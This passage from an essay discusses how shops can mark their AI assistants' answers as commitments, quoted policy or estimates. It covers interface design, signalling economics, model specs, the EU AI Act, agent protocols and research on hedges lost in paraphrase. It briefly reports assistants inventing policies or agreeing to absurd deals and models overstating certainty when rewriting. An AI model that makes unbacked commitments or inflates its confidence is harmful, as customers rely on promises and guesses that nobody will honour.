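Results about hedges can't fill this gap, because a hedge indicates how likely an answer is to be true, not what the customer can recover if it's false. The usual way of scoring reliance wouldn't suit promises either, because it counts acting on any wrong answer as a mistake, even if the shop covers the customer's loss.

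An experiment could test this with small amounts of real money. Everyone would see the same answer, with a 60% chance of being right, and could gain 1 euro by acting on it or lose 3. One group would see only the answer. A second would also read that the shop will refund 2 of the 3 euros if the answer is wrong, and acting pays on average only with this refund. A third would see the assistant say "I promise", with no refund. If the third group acts as readily as the second, the wording has persuaded them and the backing has made no difference.

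## Designing marks that people can read

A shop can put a mark in the assistant's sentence, beside one claim, around a quoted rule, on the page as a whole, or in a step the customer completes before a commitment takes effect. The mark's position affects what it can convey and whether the model or the shop's software controls it.

| Place | Force | Backing | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence | "Will", "probably" or "could" | Any name, though the model may have no right to use it | A hedge and the reason for it |
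| A label on one claim | A word such as "Estimate" | Reliable only if software attaches it | A rough level or a number |
| A panel for quoted policy | A report of a rule | The shop, for the quoted words only | None, but the customer can read the rule herself |
| A notice on the page | The same for every answer | Who runs the assistant and what it may approve | The same for every answer |
| A confirmation step | A commitment, with its terms | The shop, by name | None needed, because the shop owes what it agreed to |

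Wording is the most flexible mark. It can hedge part of a claim or name the evidence for it, and it still works when a customer hears the answer over the telephone. But the model writes the wording, so it can invent a policy and also invent a source for it.

A one-word label is quick to read but can be ambiguous. On an answer from a shop's AI, "Verified" could mean that somebody checked the claim, that the link works or that the shop will honour the answer. A label such as "Quoted from the returns policy" is harder to misread.

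A panel is useful only if the model can't produce one. Many chat windows let a model add headings, tables and bold type, so it could make an invented rule look official. The interface should reserve one design for text that software inserts, and strip anything similar from the model's output.

A notice on the page suits facts that stay the same, such as "This assistant can approve refunds of up to 1,000 euros. Every approved return has a number in your account." A customer who reads this knows in advance what a real commitment looks like.

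A confirmation step sets out the terms and waits for the customer to agree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says a model should do something similar before a sensitive or irreversible action, explaining what information it will send and who will receive it. It needn't stop for steps that the request obviously requires. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, gives an example from the version of October 2026, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the company's always-on agents also go through a separate check before they act. A shop should also use confirmations sparingly, because customers who have to confirm trivial things may click through the one that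 commits them.

### How a system could assign the marks

The safest arrangement leaves as little as possible for the model to mark. When the customer asks about her sofa, the system could work in five steps:

1. The software looks up her order, so that the answer starts from the actual sofa, price and delivery date.
2. It searches a store that holds only texts the shop has approved, each with the date it took effect and the name of the employee responsible for it.
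3. The model picks a passage by its reference number, and the software copies that passage into the panel word for word, with its date. The model never types the rule itself.
4. If she wants to return the sofa, the model asks a separate function for approval. This function is ordinary code that checks the order against the shop's conditions and limits, such as the maximum refund. If the order passes, the function issues a return number and fills in the confirmation step.
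5. The software puts everything else the model has written under the heading "The assistant's own view".

The shop can also add a filter that searches the assistant's own view for phrases such as "your return is approved" and holds back the answer if the function hasn't approved a return.

The model still interprets the question and explains the rule, but it can't create a policy or a commitment, however persuasive the customer is. If the car dealer in California had used this scheme, its chatbot's agreement to sell a Tahoe for one dollar would have appeared as the assistant's own view, and the function would have refused the price.

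### Where each step can fail

The software may look up the wrong order, for instance if the customer has bought two sofas. Showing the model and delivery date beside the answer lets her notice the mistake.

The search may find a real rule that doesn't apply. Search programs often rank passages by how closely their meaning resembles the question. A question about returning a sofa after 40 days resembles a sentence about a 45-day limit more than it resembles the clearance rule, which may be on another page. The shop can reduce this risk by storing each rule with its exceptions and using the order record to retrieve the clearance rule for a clearance sofa.

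An outdated policy is more convincing when it appears in a panel, because the wording and the date are both genuine. The shop can give each text an expiry date, after which the software stops quoting it until the responsible employee renews it. The software also needs to find the version that applied on the day of purchase, because a customer who bought her sofa before the shop cut its limit from 45 days to 30 may still have 45.

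An assistant may quote a rule correctly but misstate it in the explanation below. Suppose a store accepts returns "within 45 days of delivery" and the assistant paraphrases this as 45 days from purchase. A customer whose sofa arrived ten days after she ordered it asks about returning it 40 days after delivery. She will think she is five days late when she has five days left. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked four AI search engines and found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences the engines generated. Newer systems are probably better, but readers still can't assume that a paraphrase matches the source beside it.

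The function can approve a return by mistake if somebody has entered the wrong limits. This failure is the easiest to deal with, because the shop made the error and can honour the result.

These errors accumulate. Suppose the search finds the right rule 95% of the time, the rule is current 98% of the time, and the assistant applies it correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the customer gets a right answer only about 88% of the time, even if the panel never misquotes the shop's text. The shop therefore has to test whole answers, not just quotations.

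### The four sofa answers, rewritten

Under this scheme, the four answers might look like this:

| Mark | Answer |
|---|---|
| The shop's commitment | "Return 4471. The shop will refund 600 euros if your sofa reaches the warehouse by Friday in its packaging. Select Accept to confirm." |
| Quoted policy | "Returns policy, section 3, in force since 1 March 2026: 'Customers may return sofas within 45 days of delivery. This does not apply to clearance sofas.'" |
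| The assistant's own view: estimate | "The warehouse will probably accept the sofa without its packaging, as it did for 180 of 240 sofas last year. Return 4471 doesn't guarantee this." |
| The assistant's own view: suggestion | "If you can't find the packaging, you could telephone the warehouse before you hire a van." |

The customer can now see a conflict that the original answers hid. "We will take the sofa back" seemed to cover her sofa with or without its packaging, but "the warehouse will probably accept it" implied that the warehouse might refuse it without packaging. The shop's policy doesn't mention packaging, so the function approved only a return with the packaging, and the commitment states that condition.

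She can also work out what the packaging is worth to her. She gets 600 euros if she has it and has about a 75% chance of getting them if she doesn't, which is worth 450 euros on average. Finding the box is therefore worth up to 150 euros, and more if a refusal would also mean she had used the van for nothing.

She can't tell from the quoted policy alone whether the rule covers her sofa. The assistant could add, as its own view, "Your sofa arrived 40 days ago and isn't a clearance model, so this seems to apply to you." That inference could be wrong, but she no longer has to rely on it once the shop has issued a return number. If she sees a quotation but no return number, she knows the shop hasn't committed to anything yet.

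A careful customer could read the marks this way, but a shop would have to find out whether ordinary customers do too.

### Why a shop would mark its answers honestly

A shop benefits from sounding sure while it is selling, and from calling everything it said a guess once a customer sues. Google similarly praised its AI Overviews in public and played them down in court. If a shop can use whichever mark suits it at the time, customers learn little from the marks.

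Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it is free and doesn't commit the sender to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can be informative, but becomes less so as the two sides' interests diverge. To adapt their standard example to the warehouse, suppose the chance that it accepts a sofa is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The shop knows the chance and wants the customer to believe it is 10 points higher. If the shop could name an exact figure, it would add 10 points, the customer would learn to subtract them, and the shop would then add more, so she could not take exact figures at face value.

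At most two rough messages remain credible. "Unlikely" covers chances up to 30%, which average 15%. "Likely" covers the rest, which average 65%. When the true chance is exactly 30%, the shop wants her to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so it gains nothing by switching words. It prefers "unlikely" below 30% and "likely" above. A third message, such as "almost certain", wouldn't stay credible because the shop would be tempted to use it too often. If the shop wanted her estimate to be 25 points too high or more, she could learn nothing from any message.

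Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a message can be credible even when interests conflict. In his model, employers can't tell which applicants are able, but studying is easier for able people. If a course is the right length, only they find it worth taking, so employers can rely on the diploma even if the course taught nothing. A signal can be easy for honest users to send, as long as it is harder for people who would use it to mislead.

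A guarantee can meet this condition. Suppose marking an answer "Guaranteed" brings the shop 20 euros in extra profit, and the shop owes the customer 200 euros if the answer is wrong. The shop gains from using the mark only if the chance of an error is below 20/200, or 10%. A customer who knows these figures can infer that the shop thinks the answer is at least 90% likely to be right, whatever tone the assistant uses. If the compensation were 100 euros, she could infer only 80%, and if there were none, the shop would mark every answer "Guaranteed".

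The calculation assumes that everyone who is owed money claims it. If only one in four does, an error costs the shop 50 euros on average, and the shop profits from marking even answers that have nearly a 40% chance of being wrong. Automatic refunds would therefore make the mark both fairer and more informative.

The shop must also stand to lose something by marking a firm answer as an estimate. If the customer sees the mark before the sale, the shop may lose her to a competitor willing to commit itself. But it loses nothing if the assistant sounds sure in the chat and the word "estimate" appears only in the terms of use. The software should therefore record each mark when the customer sees it and send her a copy, so that the shop can't change the mark once there is a dispute.

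### Missing, excessive and false marks

Marking some statements changes how people read the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked Americans whether they would consider sharing news headlines. Participants who saw no warnings said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group, who saw warnings on some of the false headlines, would consider sharing 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the false headlines without a warning, probably because some took the absence of a warning to mean that somebody had checked the headline.

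That inference is partly reasonable. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, and the shop puts a warning on 10 of those. Of the 90 answers without a warning, 80 are right, so an answer without a warning is now 89% likely to be right, up from 80%. A customer makes a mistake only if she trusts these answers more than that, for instance by assuming that the shop has caught every error.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing a third group warnings on some false headlines and verification marks on some true ones. The share of unmarked false headlines that participants would have considered sharing fell to 26.9%, slightly below the level with no marks. It was now clearer that nobody had checked an unmarked headline. A shop can go further than a social network, because its software can mark everything the assistant writes. The five-step scheme does this by showing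 whatever isn't a quotation or a commitment as the assistant's own view.

People can stop noticing marks if there are too many. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the warnings didn't matter for the patient, so overriding them was often right. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant warnings may dismiss a serious one too. A shop can use fewer marks by putting one heading on a whole passage instead of a label on every sentence. It should make commitments the most conspicuous, because customers lose most when they think the shop has made a commitment when it hasn't.

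A false mark can be worse than none, because it gives the customer a reason to stop checking. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, so sites that needed to look respectable could easily get its seal. BBBOnLine, a rival programme with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

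A shop should let only its software attach the marks for policy and commitments, and have employees compare a sample of marked answers with the records. It should also honour a quoted rule that turns out to be outdated, at least for customers who relied on it. This compensates them and gives the shop a financial reason to keep its stored policies up to date.

### What developers tell their models

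The five-step scheme leaves the wording of the assistant's own view to the model, whose habits depend partly on its developer's rules. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could do serious harm. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

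This ranking discourages models from hedging everything, since a hedge makes a right answer less useful. But it doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. Suppose the five outcomes, from best to worst, score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If the chance of being right is *p*, a confident answer scores 4*p* on average, a hedged one scores 1 + 2*p*, and no answer scores 2. Hedging is then never the best choice, because a confident answer scores higher when *p* is above 50% and no answer scores higher when *p* is below 50%. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, a confident answer averages 8*p* − 4, and hedging is best when *p* is between 50% and about 83%. So a model that follows the ranking will hedge usefully only if it treats confident errors as much worse than hedged ones.

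In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the whole Spec around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including truthfulness about what the model is unsure of.

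Two of the October changes resemble parts of the marking scheme. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), models should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and shouldn't make unfounded claims about what they have saved, deleted or forgotten. They also need explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user far more than the request implies. A shop's assistant could similarly distinguish what the shop's policy states from what the assistant infers from it.

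In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rule against lying was a default that explicit instructions could override. In one example, a company wants to hide that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the approved answer begins "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." This hedge expresses no real doubt, and users who encounter such hedges have less reason to believe sincere ones. OpenAI did add that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found that the ranking of whose instructions take priority was essentially unchanged. Users can still explicitly override principles at the level where the rule against lying stood in 2025.

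Anthropic is stricter, since Claude's constitution doesn't let deployers have Claude deceive users. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "calibrated" among the qualities that the constitution counts as parts of honesty. Claude is supposed to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. An assistant that can't approve returns should therefore tell the customer so, rather than leave her waiting for approval.

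Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own statements about how models should behave. Using other models as judges, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. Both tests covered many kinds of rule and used models that are no longer the newest, so they don't show how often a current model hedges badly or exceeds its authority. But they are a good reason to enforce a refund limit in code as well as in the model's instructions.

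### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires much less than this scheme. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people are clearly informed, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. This isn't required if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious. A company that commissions an assistant and offers it under its own name can count as the provider. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

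This rule covers cases like that of Cursor's "Sam", but it would not have stopped Sam from inventing a policy.

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Under an agreement EU lawmakers reached in May 2026, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

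None of these duties requires a company to separate promises from guesses, show the source of a policy, state how likely an answer is to be right or identify who will pay if it is wrong. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 50 and to encourage codes of practice on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission began consulting on both in September 2025 and published a first draft of a code that December. Guidelines can clarify when it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI, or how prominent a notice should be, but they can't add duties to the article.

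A furniture shop in the EU could therefore comply with Article 50 by displaying "You are chatting with an AI" above the four original sofa answers. If one of those answers misstated the returns policy, the shop could still face a claim under other laws, as the clinic in Hamm did under Germany's law on unfair competition. Those laws give the shop a stronger reason than Article 50 does to show customers which of its assistant's statements it vouches for.

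## Marks for other machines and marks that survive copying

The customer might ask her own AI assistant to arrange the return with the shop's assistant, and never read the shop's answer herself. Headings and panels are of little use to a program, which needs the same information in a fixed data field. Her assistant must then tell her what the shop agreed to, and the marks can disappear when it rephrases the answer.

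### Messages that name their own act

Engineers began labelling the force of messages between programs long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, American researchers developed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, for software agents that exchange information and tasks. Each KQML message names the act the sender is performing. Vieira and colleagues explain that an agent sends "tell" to change what the receiver believes and "achieve" to change its goals.

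The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, released a very similar language in 2002. Agent Communications Vault's *FIPA-ACL Specifications* lists 22 acts, including inform, request, propose and accept-proposal. The act is the only field that every message must contain. The shop's offer to take back the sofa might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Performative (the act) | propose |
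| Sender | The shop's assistant |
| Receiver | The customer's assistant |
| Content | Refund 600 euros within a week if the sofa reaches the warehouse by Friday in its packaging |
| Ontology (a shared vocabulary) | furniture-returns |
| Reply-by | Tuesday, 18:00 |
| Conversation-id | return-4471 |

The customer's assistant can answer with "accept-proposal" and the same conversation-id, so both programs can match the acceptance to the offer. If it can't process the message, it replies "not-understood".

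FIPA's acts only partly fit the four sofa answers. The policy report and the guess about packaging would both be "inform" acts, so the shop's assistant would have to express its doubt in the message's content. The list has no act for a suggestion. The sender field identifies the program that sent the message, so the customer's assistant may not be able to tell from it which company will pay.

### What the labels mean

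A label is useful only if both sides agree on what it means, and researchers disagreed about how to define that. The early definitions draw on the same speech-act theory as Searle's classes and refer to the sender's and receiver's states of mind. Vieira and colleagues reproduce one from 1994, under which the shop's assistant can "tell" the customer's assistant that the limit is 45 days only if it believes this and knows that the customer's assistant wants to know whether it does. The act is complete once the customer's assistant knows that the shop's assistant believes the limit is 45 days, even if the limit is actually 30.

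An outsider can't check whether a program meets these conditions. Suppose the shop connects an old stock database to the network through a small program that labels everything the database produces "tell". Nobody has defined what it would mean for the database to believe something, so nobody can show that it uses the label correctly. Vieira and colleagues solve this for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which an agent's beliefs are a list that an engineer can inspect. That helps a company that writes all its own agents, but a customer can't make the shop use AgentSpeak or show her its code. A language model doesn't keep such a list.

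The computer scientist Munindar Singh made the same criticism in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), and argued that a message's meaning should be public. On his account, messages create and change commitments that one party, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor. In the version that he and others later developed, a commitment can also depend on a condition. The sofa commitment might go through these stages:

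| Day | Event | The shop's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The shop's assistant proposes the terms | None until the customer's side accepts |
| Tuesday | The customer's assistant accepts | Created: the shop owes her 600 euros if the sofa arrives by Friday in its packaging |
| Friday | The warehouse records the sofa's arrival in its packaging | Now unconditional: the shop must pay within a week |
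| The next Thursday | The bank records the refund | Discharged |

If the sofa never arrives, the commitment lapses and nobody has broken it. If the sofa arrives but the money doesn't, the shop has broken its commitment. The customer can release the shop, perhaps in exchange for a new sofa, but the shop can't release itself. Wei and colleagues applied the same rule to promises in their workplace chats.

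This suits agents with different owners because both sides can record every event in the table. An arbitrator with those records can decide, without examining either program, whether the shop kept its commitment. The shop is the debtor, so it doesn't matter whether its assistant believed or intended anything. Singh's approach can also cover "inform" by making the sender answerable for the truth of what it says.

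But the two companies still have to agree beforehand on what each act commits them to, and they can dispute the records, for instance if the warehouse says the packaging was missing. A commitment also doesn't show how likely the shop is to pay.

### Signed mandates

Protocols for agents that shop and pay also rely on records that others can check. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the user is absent, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for standards that replace passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related system for proving what a user approved.

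AP2 uses digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a particular text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes one character of the text, the check fails.

Suppose the customer wants her agent to buy a replacement sofa while she is at work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works roughly like this:

1. Her agent drafts *open mandates*, which set limits such as the permitted shops, the acceptable sofas and her budget. She approves them on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
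2. The open mandates include her agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them. They should also expire as soon as is practical.
3. The shop signs the final terms of the sale.
4. Her agent signs *closed mandates* for the purchase and the payment. These contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact terms the shop signed.
5. The shop's ordinary code checks the signatures and her limits on the purchase, and the payment companies check her limits on the payment. Each side then issues a receipt.

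If she is present, she can skip the open mandates and approve the final terms herself.

These records can be useful long after the sale. In a sample purchase in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the shop signs terms for a pair of trainers that include "30-day returns". A customer who bought her sofa before the shop cut its return limit from 45 days to 30 could produce the old limit with the shop's signature on it. UCP (2026), a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2, requires the customer-side signature to cover the shop's signature, which ties her approval to the terms the shop signed.

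A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a certain key approved a certain text. AP2 accepts a signature from either the user or an approved company that provides agents. When the company signs, the shop is relying on the company's word that the user agreed.

The signature doesn't prove that the text is true. AP2 doesn't restrict what the shop puts in the terms it signs, so the shop could sign terms that describe a pine frame as solid oak. The customer could then prove that the shop made this false claim. Similarly, signing "The warehouse will probably accept the sofa" wouldn't make an assistant's guess more likely to be right.

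A mandate may also fail to match what the customer wanted. Her agent drafts it, and she might approve it without noticing that it allows clearance sofas, which she couldn't return. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, writes that disputes depend on what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. A customer misled about the returns policy has a different complaint, because her agent may have stayed within every limit she set.

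AP2 also does not specify how to settle disputes or how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another. Other standards bodies are working on the same records. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for companies that handle a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

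### What rewriting does to hedges

When the customer's assistant reports back to her, it usually rewrites what the shop's assistant wrote. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rewriting preserves how sure a statement sounds. They gave five models 397 scientific findings to paraphrase or rewrite as news, and 800 sentences from radiology reports to paraphrase or simplify for patients. Another model judged which version sounded surer.

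The certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and four of the five made at least half of the most tentative scientific findings sound more certain. When a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation, one model stated that lung disease was the cause.

These rates include slight changes, and people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues compared their judging model with 129 people and found that it matched the group's average judgment better than a typical person did. The rates were lower when models worked on whole documents. In academic abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of claims, but it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell.

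Repeated rewriting can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase.

Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of news rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the original from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes were split about equally between increases and decreases, so anyone who checked only the average would wrongly think the problem was solved.

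Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied longer chains. They had Gemini 3 Flash pass on the "important parts" of a 195-word news article 100 times, with each copy of the model seeing only the previous message. Of the 26 details they tracked, about nine survived on average, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The town's name always survived, while hedges had a half-life of one step, though that figure is rough because the article contained only two hedges.

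In a second experiment, they used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten sounded moderately confident. The tentative texts had come to sound more certain, as in Belem's study, and the very assertive ones less certain. Few real messages pass through 100 assistants, but if shorter chains have a milder version of this effect, the shop's firm commitment and its assistant's guess will start to sound alike. People who read the relayed texts found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

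Some hedges may be more likely than others to be lost in summaries. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that models condensing transcripts of Japanese health videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. If the same is true of English chats, a summary may drop "I'm not sure, but", the kind of first-person hedge that helped people most in Kim's experiment.

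None of these experiments tested whether a summary preserves the difference between a promise and a forecast, or between a shop's policy and an assistant's opinion.

### Getting a lost mark back

The safest way to keep a mark is to pass it on unchanged. The customer's assistant can summarise the shop's message while its software shows the original beside the summary, with the act, the sender and the return number intact. This stops working once the customer pastes the summary into an email or a smart speaker reads it out, and she then needs a way to recover the mark.

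The shop could sign each answer together with its mark and date. Anyone with an exact copy could then confirm that it came from the shop and that the shop had marked it as an estimate. But the check fails if an assistant rewords a sentence, so a failed check doesn't show whether the text was harmlessly paraphrased or forged. Screenshots and spoken answers usually carry no signature.

A provenance record lists where a statement came from and what each program did to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching signed versions of such records to images, videos and other files. Many websites strip this data from uploads, and a person who copies one sentence out of a document leaves the record behind. Even a complete record shows only that an assistant summarised the shop's answer, so a reader still has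 to compare the two to see whether the summary is faithful.

A link back to the source is simpler but often more robust. "Return 4471" survives a screenshot or a telephone call, and the customer can look it up in her account. But an assistant may drop the number or get it wrong, the shop may delete or change the page, and many people won't look. A signed copy kept by the customer would protect her if the shop changed its records.

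A missing mark is easier to notice on a commitment than on a guess. If the shop's commitment loses its return number, the customer can notice that the number is missing and ask for it. If "The warehouse will probably accept the sofa" loses "probably", the sentence is still complete, so she has no reason to suspect a change. An assistant that receives an unmarked statement should therefore not treat it as anyone's commitment until it has checked with the source.

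The shop can also write its guesses so that the doubt is harder to remove. "Last year the warehouse refused 60 of 240 sofas without packaging" contains no hedge that an assistant could drop when summarizing. The assistant could still leave out the whole sentence, and percentages disappeared almost as quickly as hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. But that omission is less harmful than a lost hedge, because a customer who hears nothing about packaging can still ask about it, while one who is told that the warehouse will accept the sofa may hire the van without asking.
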